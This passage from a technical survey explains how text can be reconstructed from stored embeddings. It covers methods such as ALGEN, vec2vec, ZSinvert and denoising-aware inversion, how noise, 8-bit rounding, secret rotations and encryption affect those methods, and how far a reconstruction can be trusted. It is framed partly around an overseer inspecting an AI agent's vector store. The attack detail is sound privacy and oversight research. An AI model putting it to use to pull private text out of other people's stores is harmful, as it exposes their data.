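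Xiao attributes the gap between this model and vec2text to the lack of feedback, since the model never checks whether its output has the right embedding. Other trained inverters from 2026 do check this. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), which deals with embeddings with added noise, uses up to seven million texts and trains an iterative corrector much like vec2text's.

### A few leaked pairs

A reader who can't query the encoder may still have some records that contain both an embedding and its text. An operator might have deleted the text from old records only, or a breach might have exposed a few complete ones. The reader can embed the same text with an encoder they do have and learn how the two encoders' embeddings relate.

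Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use this relation to translate the stored embeddings. They first train an inverter for an encoder of their own, using 150,000 public sentences. They then embed the leaked texts with that encoder and calculate

W = (EᵀE)⁻¹ EᵀL

E again holds the embeddings from the hidden target encoder, and L those from the local one. The calculation is nearly the same as in Zero2Text, but it maps from the target encoder's space to the local one. Multiplying a stored embedding by W gives a vector that the local inverter can decode. Calculating W takes one step, and the inverter can be reused for any encoder, so each additional store takes very little extra work.

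Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on six encoders, including two from OpenAI.

| What the reader has | ROUGE-L (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of embeddings | 7 |
| 1 leaked pair | about 10 |
| 30 leaked pairs | over 20 |
| 1,000 leaked pairs | 38 to 46 |
| Embeddings from the local encoder itself | 54 |

With one leaked pair, ALGEN scores 10, only three points above the inverter's score on random vectors, where any overlap comes from common words. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes one pair as enough for a partly successful attack. Thirty pairs give a clearer signal. With 1,000 pairs, the remaining weakness is mostly the inverter, which scores only 54 even on the embeddings it was trained to invert, so a stronger local inverter could improve ALGEN without more leaked data.

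ALGEN's formula requires the text of each leaked record as well as its embedding, since the reader must embed that text locally to get L. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) instead lists ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, which would make it far more widely usable.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* describes another way to use leaked pairs, which is to train a surrogate encoder that imitates the hidden one. The surrogate consists of a ready-made encoder, such as GTR, followed by a linear layer. The attacker trains it on the leaked pairs to produce embeddings similar to the hidden encoder's and to preserve the similarities between texts. An additional network is trained to distinguish real embeddings from imitations, while the surrogate is trained to make them harder to distinguish. The attacker can then embed as many public texts as needed with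 the surrogate and train an inverter on the results.

The table compares this with training GEIA on the leaked pairs alone. Scores are ROUGE-L, out of 100, for Wikipedia-based QNLI sentences encoded with Sentence-BERT.

| Leaked pairs | GEIA on the pairs alone | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 8,000 | 12.6 | 19.3 |

The surrogate clearly helps, but a score of 19 is still well below what GEIA reached with far more training pairs. The public texts didn't have to match the hidden ones closely. Using small talk from PersonaChat as the public text lowered ROUGE-L only from 19.3 to 18.0.

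The surrogate attack did much better on narrower questions. On MIMIC-III hospital notes, it identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. High accuracy can be misleading, because always answering "no" for a rare disease is nearly always right. Still, a reader who only needs to sort records by a few known attributes may get useful answers from embeddings even when the original wording can't be recovered.

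Kim and colleagues compared Zero2Text with the methods that need training, and gave each of those methods 1,000 training pairs made from general web text. They tested all the methods on MS MARCO passages. The table shows the results for text-embedding-3-small. BLEU-2 counts shared words and word pairs, and the last column compares the reconstruction's embedding with the target embedding.

| Method | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 | Cosine similarity to target |
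|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate attack | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Vec2text | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| ALGEN | 13.7 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Zero2Text | 25.6 | 17.1 | 0.70 |

Vec2text normally trains on millions of pairs, so its score here doesn't indicate how well it usually performs. But the table shows that a reader with a limited number of queries should use them on the records themselves instead of on training data.

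ALGEN's score is harder to reconcile with the results Chen and colleagues reported. With 1,000 pairs for text-embedding-3-large, they got a ROUGE-L of 41, while Kim and colleagues got 15 for the same encoder. Chen and colleagues took the leaked pairs and the test texts from the same collection, whereas Kim and colleagues took them from different ones. Differences in text length may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues report that their attack transfers across subjects, but a score of 15 suggests that leaked pairs are much less useful when they don't resemble the records the reader wants. Pairs from the same store would usually be best.

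### Finding out which encoder it was

The encoder can often be identified even when a store has no text or configuration, so the most difficult methods may not be necessary. The length of the embeddings rules out many candidates. For visual document search, Liu and colleagues identified the right encoder among 13 from the stored vectors alone.

Raelijohn and colleagues developed a test for someone who can use the search system but can't see its embeddings. It requires that the system search a public collection of documents and that the true encoder be on a list of candidates. The tester sends a query and notes which documents come back, in any order. They then run the same query on their own copy of the collection with each candidate encoder. For the two sets of documents A and B, they calculate the Jaccard index:

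J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. The right encoder should always return the same documents and give J = 1, so any candidate with a lower value can be ruled out. Ordinary questions often don't distinguish the candidates, because several encoders may find the same answers. Raelijohn and colleagues therefore also use strings of random letters and fragments such as "Short answer only", which have no natural match among the documents. Some of these queries still distinguished encoders when a second model re-ordered the results.

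If the encoder is public or commercially available, the reader can query it and use any method that requires queries. The reader is limited to the vectors only if the encoder is private or the operator has fine-tuned it.

### Vectors alone

Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec for a reader who has a large set of embeddings from an unknown encoder, no matching texts and no way to query the encoder. The method converts the embeddings into the space of an encoder the reader controls. ALGEN also does this, but it learns the conversion from leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, which vec2vec doesn't need.

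The method relies on a conjecture that Jha and colleagues call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis: networks trained on the same kind of data for the same purpose learn a common underlying structure, even when their raw vectors look unrelated. If two encoders arrange texts in nearly the same pattern, it should be possible to align the patterns without knowing which vectors represent the same text.

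Vec2vec has an input network and an output network for each encoder, with a shared network between them. It passes an embedding from the unknown encoder through that encoder's input network, the shared network and then the known encoder's output network. Training combines four losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Converted embeddings that another network can distinguish from real ones |
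| Reconstruction | Changes to an embedding that passes through the shared network and back into its own space |
| Cycle consistency | Changes to an embedding after conversion to the other space and back |
| Vector space preservation | Changes in how similar texts are to one another |

The adversarial loss compares whole populations of embeddings, so it doesn't require pairs. On its own, it would not penalize a converter that turned every medical text into a plausible embedding of a sports report. The other losses discourage such mismatches by preserving the relations between texts. For one pair of encoders, GTE and GTR, the complete method placed 91% of converted embeddings closest to the correct counterpart among 8,192 candidates. When Jha and colleagues removed the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the adversarial comparison inside the shared network, the rate dropped to zero.

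For texts from the same source as the training data (Google search questions and the Wikipedia passages that answer them), the rate was between 82% and 100% across pairs of text encoders. Jha and colleagues trained several converters and used the best, because adversarial training is unstable. In their follow-up test on hospital notes, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%, with the highest rates between encoders built on BERT.

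A lot of data is needed. In the next experiment, Jha and colleagues kept a million embeddings from the known encoder, GTR, and reduced the number from GTE, which they treated as unknown.

| Embeddings from the unknown encoder | Correct counterpart ranked first |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

A store with a few thousand records is therefore too small. The kind of text in the store also matters. In every test, the converter had trained on the unknown encoder's embeddings of search questions and Wikipedia passages, even when it later converted hospital notes. Someone who stole a hospital's vector store would have only embeddings of notes to train on. Aligning those with embeddings of other kinds of text is likely to be harder, because the two sets of embeddings would no longer have the same shape.

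Correctly matching a converted embedding among 8,192 candidates doesn't mean its text can be recovered. Converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with those the known encoder would have produced. A wrong birthday and town can lower the similarity by as little as 0.01, so a corrector that revised text to match the converted embedding would have the wrong target.

Jha and colleagues therefore looked for partial information. To infer a tweet's topic, they embedded the names of 19 topics with the known encoder and chose the topic whose embedding was closest to the tweet's converted embedding. They were right for 24% to 38% of tweets, about the same as with real embeddings from a single encoder. For hospital notes, they checked whether any of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, applied to the patient. When the encoders were built on different networks, at least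 one did for 9% to 36% of notes, compared with 76% to 100% using real embeddings.

They also ran ZSinvert on the converted embeddings of 50 Enron emails. For the pair of encoders that worked best, a language model judged that 80% of the outputs revealed something about the email. One email began "Subject: Trades for 3/1/02" and was addressed to John, and the output mentioned future transactions and "John G". Such output would tell a reader which emails concern trading and perhaps who received one, but it lacks the date and the details of the trades.

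*mini-vec2vec* (2025) does the same kind of alignment with linear transformations, which are simpler to train than vec2vec's networks. If such methods need fewer embeddings, smaller stores would become vulnerable, though the inverter would still have to work from imprecisely converted embeddings.

### The methods by access

The results in the table come from different texts and encoders, so they show what kind of output to expect but can't be used to rank the methods.

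| Access | Method | What it needs first | What it recovers | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and a log of likely texts | Lookup | The same chunking as the store | The exact text, if it is in the log | About $7 per million texts of 70 tokens |
| Weights and hidden states for every token | SipIt | A left-to-right language model | The exact text | Doesn't work on a single embedding |
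| Weights and one embedding | Gradient search | Nothing | Almost no words from BERT | Finds related words instead of the original ones |
| Unlimited queries | Vec2text | Millions of pairs and days of training | Up to 92% of 32-token passages exactly | New models for each encoder |
| Queries for each record | ZSinvert | A general correction model | Token F1 of 50 to 60 | About 90 seconds per record |
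| Fewer queries for each record | Zero2Text | A local encoder | ROUGE-L of 19 to 26 on web passages | Loose wording, basic Latin characters only |
| Past queries only | Diffusion inverter | Two million pairs | 13.1% exact match at best, possibly on familiar texts | No check against the target embedding |
| About 1,000 leaked pairs | ALGEN | One local inverter | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 on similar texts, about 15 on others | Depends on how well the pairs match the records |
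| 500 to 8,000 leaked pairs | Surrogate encoder | Public texts | ROUGE-L of 14 to 19, and some attributes | Little of the original wording |
| Vectors alone | Vec2vec | At least 50,000 embeddings from the store | Topics, some names and attributes | Conversion too imprecise for exact text |

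## When stored vectors have been rounded, noised or transformed

The vectors in a store often differ from those the encoder produced, usually because the operator has quantised them (stored each number with fewer bits) to save space. A GTR-base embedding takes up 3,072 bytes at 32 bits per number and 768 bytes at 8 bits, so four times as many fit in the same memory. Some operators also alter embeddings to protect the text, for example by adding random noise, multiplying them by a secret number or encrypting them.

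Most tests of these measures used inverters trained on unaltered embeddings, so the results show how well the measures stop a thief with ready-made software. An overseer, however, may know exactly how the operator altered the embeddings and can train an inverter for that format.

### How far noise moves an embedding

Morris and colleagues tested a simple defence, in which the operator adds a separate random number to each number in the embedding:

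f_noisy(x) = f(x) + λε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

Each entry of ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the scale of the noise.

A scale of 0.01 sounds negligible, but the entries of an embedding are small too. In a vector of length 1 with d = 768 dimensions, a typical entry is about 1/√768, or 0.036. The small changes also add up across dimensions, and the noise has a total length of about λ√d, which is 0.28 for λ = 0.01. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the similarity between the noisy embedding and the original:

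cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + λ²d)

These formulas give the first three columns of the table. The last two are measurements by Morris and colleagues, who embedded 32-token texts with GTR-base and ran ten rounds of vec2text. NDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 for the ranking of the top ten search results.

| Noise scale λ | Length of the noise | Cosine similarity to the original | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
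| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A scale of 0.01 is attractive to an operator because it reduces search quality by only 2% while reducing BLEU to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the datasets and found the same pattern.

The main text of the original paper misstates the noise level at which BLEU drops by 10% and search is unaffected. It gives 0.1, but the paper's appendix shows that the correct level is 0.001 and that 0.1 destroys search. The geometry supports the appendix, since noise at 0.1 leaves a vector with a similarity of 0.34 to the original, which is of little use for search.

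The geometry assumes embeddings of length 1. GTR-base normally produces embeddings of that length, but Morris and colleagues took their vectors from before its last layer, so the lengths may have been different. The lengths can't have been much greater than 1, or noise of 0.1 would have done less damage to search.

### Why search survives when vec2text fails

Only the part of the noise that points along the query's embedding affects a record's search score. For a query of length 1, this part is typically about λ, so at λ = 0.01 the noise shifts a score by about 0.01, even though its total length is 0.28. At λ = 0.1, the shifts are ten times larger, and in a store of a million records the largest increase is nearly 0.5, enough to push irrelevant records to the top.

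Vec2text's corrector, by contrast, takes the whole difference between the target embedding and the guess's embedding as input. A guess with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, such as the one that gets Nabo Gass's birthday and town wrong, is about 0.14 away from it. Noise of length 0.28 is twice as long as the difference the corrector has to use, and the corrector was not trained on such noise.

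Noise is a bigger problem for a reader who can query the encoder only through an interface that adds noise. The guess's embedding is then noisy too, and the combined noise has a length of 0.39. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* calls this the "Double Noise Trap". As the guess improves, the real difference between the two embeddings shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

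Noise of 0.01 still leaves a lot of information about the text. Suppose a reader with a noise-free encoder compares the true text with a wrong guess, and their embeddings are a distance δ apart. The wrong guess looks closer to the noisy target only if the noise along the line between them exceeds δ/2. The probability of this is

P(wrong guess wins) = Φ(−δ / 2λ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.14 and λ = 0.01, this is about one in a trillion. For two texts that differ by very little, with δ = 0.02, it is 16%. Noise at this scale can therefore hide a comma but not a wrong town, provided that the search proposes the right text in the first place.

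This changes how to look up known texts. A logged text that exactly matches a stored record should now score about 0.96 instead of 1, and a near match that would have scored 0.99 should score about 0.95.

A standard result in information theory limits how many bits about the original a noisy embedding can carry:

bits ≤ (d/2) × log₂(1 + 1/(dλ²))

A 768-dimensional embedding can carry at most about 3,970 bits with noise at a scale of 0.001, 1,460 at 0.01 and 68 at 0.1. Specifying a 32-token passage takes about 480 bits. At 0.01, the limit is three times that, so exact recovery may still be possible, although the encoder may not use all of the capacity. At 0.1, even if a language model narrowed each token to 16 options, identifying the passage would take 128 bits, more than the embedding can carry.

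### What a clean-trained inverter still recovers

BLEU makes the noise defence look stronger than it is. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text on GTR-base embeddings with noise of 0.01, using 100 embeddings from each of ten datasets, with texts cut to 32 tokens. On Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, adding the noise reduced BLEU from 87 to 9, but reduced ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, only from 97 to 44. Across the ten datasets, ROUGE-1 with noise was between 36 and 44.

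The reconstructions shared about four in ten words with the originals but few phrases. Some of the shared words are common ones that would appear in any English text. Morris and colleagues caution that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out broader inferences, such as which area of medicine a note is about.

### Methods that allow for noise

ZSinvert, which has a language model propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target, should be less sensitive to noise. Zhang and colleagues tested it on noisy embeddings, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes the method as somewhat robust.

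This robustness makes sense because ZSinvert uses the target embedding mainly to rank candidates, and noise of 0.01 barely affects a ranking. Vec2text is far more accurate on clean embeddings, but someone with a noisy store and no time to retrain may do better with ZSinvert, provided they have a noise-free encoder to embed the candidates. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, ZSinvert's output from noisy embeddings is often hard to read and follows the original wording only loosely.

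An alternative is to train vec2text on noisy embeddings. Zhuang and colleagues tried this, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes the results as largely insufficient. The capacity calculation suggests that missing information is not the main obstacle at a noise level of 0.01. The inverter has to learn to filter out noise and write text at the same time, from one noisy copy of each embedding.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* separates these tasks by placing a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean embedding, in front of vec2text. It assumes that the reader never sees a clean embedding and can query only the noisy encoder. The reader must know the noise scale, but can measure it by sending the same text repeatedly, since the returned embeddings differ only in their noise. With 768 dimensions, ten queries are enough to estimate the scale to within about 1%.

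The denoiser adds a correction r(y) to the noisy embedding y. Normally, one would train it by comparing its output with the clean embedding. Here there is none, so training minimises a different quantity:

L = ‖r(y)‖² + 2λ² div r(y)

The first term keeps the correction small. In the second, div r(y) measures how the correction changes with y, and it is negative when the correction opposes small displacements. For Gaussian noise, minimising L is equivalent, on average, to minimising the squared distance to the unseen clean embedding, a result that follows from Charles Stein's work.

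Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train the denoiser on noisy embeddings alone.
2. Train the inverter to write each text from its denoised embedding.
3. Train both together, so that the denoiser preserves the details the inverter needs.
4. Train the corrector with denoised embeddings of both the target and the guess.

Compared with vec2text in the same noisy setting, this raised BLEU by about 154% and token F1 and ROUGE-L by 32% to 60%. These gains are relative, so if vec2text had a BLEU of 10, the new score would be about 25, well short of the 80 that Morris and colleagues measured without noise. The result still shows that noise of 0.01 gives less protection than tests with inverters trained on clean embeddings suggest.

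An overseer often has an easier task. With access to the noise-free encoder, they can embed any number of public texts, add noise themselves and train the denoiser h directly on the known answer:

minimise over h: ‖h(f(x) + λε) − f(x)‖²

Even a reader limited to the noisy interface can get close to this by embedding each training text many times and averaging the results. Averaging over a hundred queries reduces noise of 0.01 to 0.001. If an agent saved the same text several times and the software added new noise each time, the stored vectors can be averaged too, and four copies halve the noise.

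### The puzzle of 8-bit rounding

Seputis and colleagues tested whether ordinary 8-bit quantisation protects embeddings. In one version, the software scales each embedding so that its largest entry becomes 127, then rounds every entry to a whole number:

q = round(127 × e / max(e))

To use the embedding, it reverses the scaling:

ê = q × max(e) / 127

If the largest entry is 0.12, an entry of 0.021 becomes 22 and is restored as 0.0208. The other version, zeropoint quantisation, maps the range from the smallest entry to the largest onto 256 whole numbers. The table shows results for the first version, using the released vec2text weights for GTR-base. Zeropoint quantisation gave BLEU scores within one point of these.

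| Dataset | BLEU, unrounded | BLEU, 8-bit | NDCG@10, unrounded | NDCG@10, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA (finance) | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora (questions) | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| SciFact (science) | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

Rounding hardly changed search quality, but BLEU fell by about two thirds on ArguAna and NFCorpus. If this holds generally, operators who round embeddings to save space also get substantial protection against reconstruction. Seputis and colleagues explain that rounding removes the fine detail needed for reconstruction but keeps the coarse relations needed for search.

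The size of the rounding error makes that explanation doubtful. In an embedding of length 1 with 768 dimensions, the largest entry would be about 0.12 if the entries followed a bell curve. Each rounding step would then be 0.12/127, or about 0.00094. Rounding errors are spread evenly over half a step in either direction, so their typical size is 0.00094/√12, or about 0.00027. Across all 768 dimensions, the error vector has a length of about 0.008, compared with 1 for the embedding.

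| Change to the embedding | Typical error per entry | Total length | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 0.00027 (estimate) | 0.008 | 24% to 68% |
| Gaussian noise, λ = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 10% |

Rounding appears to have harmed reconstruction much more than the noise that lowered BLEU by only 10%, even though the estimated rounding error is about a quarter the size of that noise.

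A few very large entries could explain part of this, because they would make the rounding steps coarser for all the others. But one entry would have to be 0.44, over ten times the typical size, just to raise the rounding error to the level of the 0.001 noise. Embeddings much longer than 1 would also have larger rounding errors, but then noise of 0.1 should not have ruined search. Differences between texts are also an unlikely cause, since Seputis and colleagues reproduced the noise results on the same five datasets.

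Seputis and colleagues report that Zhuang and colleagues also found that quantisation hinders vec2text without harming search. But Zhuang and colleagues used different quantisation methods, so their finding doesn't explain why such a small 8-bit error should matter so much. A software fault, such as a mistake in restoring the scale, could be the cause, but there is no direct evidence of one. Seputis and colleagues have published their code, so another team could measure how far rounding actually moves the embeddings. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on 8-bit storage for protection.

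Storing vectors at 16-bit precision should make almost no difference to reconstruction. Rounding a vector of length 1 to 16-bit floating-point numbers changes it by about 0.0002, which is less than a hundredth of the length of the noise vector at the 0.001 level. Elaasar and Lopes list 16-bit precision for the encoder in their training settings, and their inverters still recovered many short instructions exactly.

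### Secret multipliers and rotations

Zhuang and colleagues propose a transformation, secret to each user, that preserves the search ranking. Feng and colleagues describe it as multiplying all stored and query embeddings by the same secret number. This scales every dot product by the same factor, so the results keep their order, but an inverter trained on ordinary embeddings receives vectors of an unfamiliar length.

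Anyone who can read the stored vectors can undo secret scaling by dividing each vector by its own length. This restores the original embeddings exactly if the encoder produces embeddings of length 1. Otherwise, it recovers only their direction, but an attacker can still train an inverter on embeddings scaled to length 1. Feng and colleagues consider secret scaling equivalent to no defence.

A secret rotation would be harder to undo. The operator multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles, so (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b and search works as before. Normalising a stored vector doesn't reverse the rotation, because each of its numbers is now a mixture of all the original ones.

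But a rotation is still a linear map, and an attacker can recover it from known texts. Someone who has the encoder and knows the texts of 768 records with linearly independent embeddings can solve for Q exactly. ALGEN computes a matrix from leaked pairs in essentially the same way. Fewer pairs would give an approximate answer. A large store might not require any, since vec2vec aligned embeddings from different encoders without pairs, and a rotated copy of the same encoder's embeddings has exactly the same internal structure as the original. Jha and colleagues did not test vec2vec on rotated embeddings.

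### Encryption

Proper encryption leaves no such structure. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system whose encrypted embeddings look like uniformly random numbers. To test the system, the paper converts the encrypted data into vectors of the length vec2text expects for ada-002 and counts an attack as successful if the output matches any of the private content.

The researchers also passed encrypted data to a small Llama chat model as if it were an embedding. The model wrote grammatical text unrelated to the original. Random vectors also produced grammatical text, and decoding the same one several times gave texts with very different meanings. Someone who doesn't realise that a store is encrypted could therefore mistake the invented text for its contents.

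Inversion requires the key. Anyone who has it can recover the embeddings unchanged and use any of the usual methods.

### Replacing a document's embedding with those of queries

Feng and colleagues propose a defence that never stores a document's own embedding. A language model writes a varied set of questions and search phrases that the document could answer. The system sorts these queries into ten groups by meaning, picks one from each group and stores the embeddings of those ten in random order among the embeddings for other documents. A separate list links each embedding to its document. When the embedding of a user's question is close to a stored one, the system uses the list to fetch the document.

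An inverter can at best recover the query. Vec2text's output had an average ROUGE-1 of 27 when compared with the document, and on every dataset the score was lower than with noise of 0.01. Search quality was close to that of an ordinary store on most datasets, though NDCG@10 fell from 0.41 to 0.34 on ArguAna. The operator also has to store ten embeddings per document and run a language model over the whole collection.

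Feng and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the method and tries to recover all ten queries for a document and reconstruct the text from them. Average ROUGE-1 rose to 34. This score may underestimate how useful the queries are to an overseer. Together, they contained between 48% and 80% of each document's tokens on average, depending on the dataset, and they name its main topics. An overseer who has the list linking queries to documents can read each document's queries as a rough summary. An inverter cannot recover any detail that no query mentions, because the store doesn't contain it.

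### Reading a store whose format is known

Someone who has already collected millions of texts with their clean embeddings can adapt an inverter to rounded or noisy embeddings without calling the encoder again for training pairs. They can round the clean embeddings or add noise to them on their own machine. If they add noise, the software should draw new noise on each pass through the data so that the inverter can't memorise it.

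For an 8-bit store, the overseer should round the embeddings of the guesses the same way. The right text then reproduces the stored whole numbers exactly, as long as the encoder gives the same output each time. An 8-bit GTR-base embedding still has 6,144 bits, almost 13 times what a 32-token passage needs. Seputis and colleagues suggest that an inverter trained on quantised embeddings could recover some of the lost text, but they didn't train one. The rounding error appears to be small, so such an inverter would probably come close to the results for unrounded embeddings.

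Noise of 0.01 is a bigger obstacle. The overseer can still look up logged texts and use ZSinvert to get a rough idea of what other records say. A denoiser trained on clean embeddings might recover more of the wording, but the published results don't support expecting exact text. If nobody recorded the noise scale, the overseer can estimate it from the lengths of the stored vectors, as long as the encoder produces embeddings of length 1 and the operator didn't rescale them afterwards. Noise of 0.01 increases the average length to about 1.04.

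If the operator has encrypted the vectors or rotated them with a secret matrix, the simplest solution is to ask for the key or the matrix. An overseer who expects to inspect an encrypted store should arrange access to the key before the agent starts writing to the store, because retraining can't make up for a lost key.

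## Checking whether a reconstruction is right

Anyone who can still query the encoder can test a reconstruction by re-embedding it. The reconstruction's score is the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the stored one.

This test is better at exposing errors than at confirming details. If the encoder always returns the same vector for the same text and the store has kept it unchanged, the true text scores 1. A reconstruction with a lower score must differ from the original, but the score doesn't show whether the difference is a comma or a name. A score of exactly 1 identifies the original as long as collisions are rare.

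The highest attainable score is sometimes below 1. In a store with noise of 0.01, even the true text scores about 0.96. The reader can measure this maximum by embedding a few texts known to be in the store and comparing the results with their stored vectors. The scores in the rest of this section come from unaltered embeddings, where the maximum is 1.

### What a score of 0.99 can hide

In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong day of birth and the wrong town scored 0.99. The same problem appears in the averages for vec2text. With their strongest search, Morris and colleagues measured a mean similarity of 0.99 for both GTR-base on 32-token passages and ada-002 on 81-token passages. The reconstructions were exact for 92% of the GTR-base passages but only 8% of the ada-002 passages.

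Rounding hides some differences between scores. Cosine similarities of 0.986 and 0.994 both round to 0.99, but for embeddings of length 1 they correspond to distances of 0.17 and 0.11 from the target. A reader should therefore keep at least four decimal places.

A given score also means different things under different encoders. The first guesses of vec2text's inverter averaged 0.91 for GTR-base, with a token F1 of 67. For ada-002 on the longer passages they averaged 0.95, yet the F1 was 54. Some encoders give high scores to almost any pair of texts. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that encoders from the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated as unrelated. Most of the other encoders gave the same pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

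The similarity score is also a weaker check when the search used it to choose the text, because a search that keeps whatever raises the score will end with a high one even if the wording is wrong. ZSinvert illustrates this because its last stage uses a correction model that is not given the target embedding. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for web passages before and after that stage.

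| Encoder | Token F1 before | Token F1 after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 32 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GTE | 38 | 53 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Contriever | 59 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The correction model brought the wording closer to the original under every encoder, but the embedding similarity fell each time. Choosing the version with the higher similarity would usually have meant keeping the worse text. Similarity is a more reliable guide when it is close to 1, because very few texts other than the original score that high.

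### Why wrong details read well

An inverter combines what the embedding indicates about a text with what it has learned about language in general. When it has to choose between two words, A and B, the odds are roughly

odds of A over B = (how much more common A is in such a sentence) × (how strongly the embedding favours A)

Suppose a record mentions a 17% discount. In this invented example, "10%" is 20 times as common as "17%" in such sentences, but the embedding is five times as likely if the text says "17%". The inverter then rates "10%" as four times as likely as "17%". The reconstructed sentence has the wrong discount, and the error is hard to notice because 10% is the more usual figure. This process tends to replace unusual details, which may be the ones an overseer cares about most.

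In one sample output from Elaasar and Lopes, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, embedded with text-embedding-3-small, became one about the disease's symptoms and treatment. The reconstruction is a sensible question, but it omits adults and adds treatment. The researchers caution that some of the texts shown fall outside the length range of the main test, so the samples illustrate kinds of error but don't indicate how common those errors are.

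A high score for similar meaning doesn't show that a reconstruction is right. On ordinary prose, Elaasar and Lopes measured a BERTScore of at least 87 out of 100 for every encoder and kind of text, even where the exact-match rate was only 9%. They didn't separately measure how often names and numbers were right. They also didn't run the inverter with shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much of the output came only from language patterns the inverter had learned.

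A reader can easily add that control by inverting a set of embeddings and scoring each output against the text of a different record. If 30% of the outputs match the wrong record on topic, a 40% match rate with the correct records is weak evidence that the inverter recovered any information from the embeddings.

### Negations

Encoders often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent. Across nine encoders, similarity to the original was 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. The negation scored higher with eight encoders and tied with the ninth.

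Cao then took a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate one sentence in each pair. The table shows how often, on average across the encoders, the original sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner.

| Human rating of the pair (0 to 1) | Negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

In other words, adding "not" changed the encoders' embeddings about as much as altering some important information in a sentence. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports a similar pattern in biomedical text. On average, every model scored sentences as more similar to their negated or opposite-word versions than it scored pairs that experts had rated highly similar, though the sample was too small for a significance test. Encoders may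 also have trouble with statements of certainty, since *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes extra training to help them distinguish hedged claims as well as negated ones.

The embedding may still encode the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved embeddings from an image-text model's text encoder by 31% of their length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For two embeddings of equal length, a shift of that size gives a cosine similarity of 0.95, in line with Cao's results.

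Cao also made more use of this information without retraining the encoder. The method gives each of the embedding's numbers a weight based on how much it helps, on average, to separate negations from paraphrases. This made the comparison between texts much better at detecting negation. Cao tested it on sentences whose text was known, so its value for checking reconstructions has not yet been measured.

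The risk that a reconstruction reverses the original's meaning depends on how good the reconstruction is. A loose one that scores 0.90 could easily have the meaning reversed, and adding or removing a "not" might even raise its score. A short reconstruction that scores 0.999 is much less likely to differ from the original only by a "not", because that change usually lowers the score by more than 0.001. A high score is weaker evidence for longer passages, since one word has less influence on the embedding.

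### Numbers

Changing a number can move an embedding even less. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about John Smith's shareholding that differed only in the number, from 1 to 1,000. They embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and compared each version with the next. The similarities clustered near 1. The same numbers embedded without the sentence were easier to tell apart.

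Their main experiment used 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers differing only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. On average, thirteen encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For whole numbers up to 999, text-embedding-3-small was correct 52.7% of the time.

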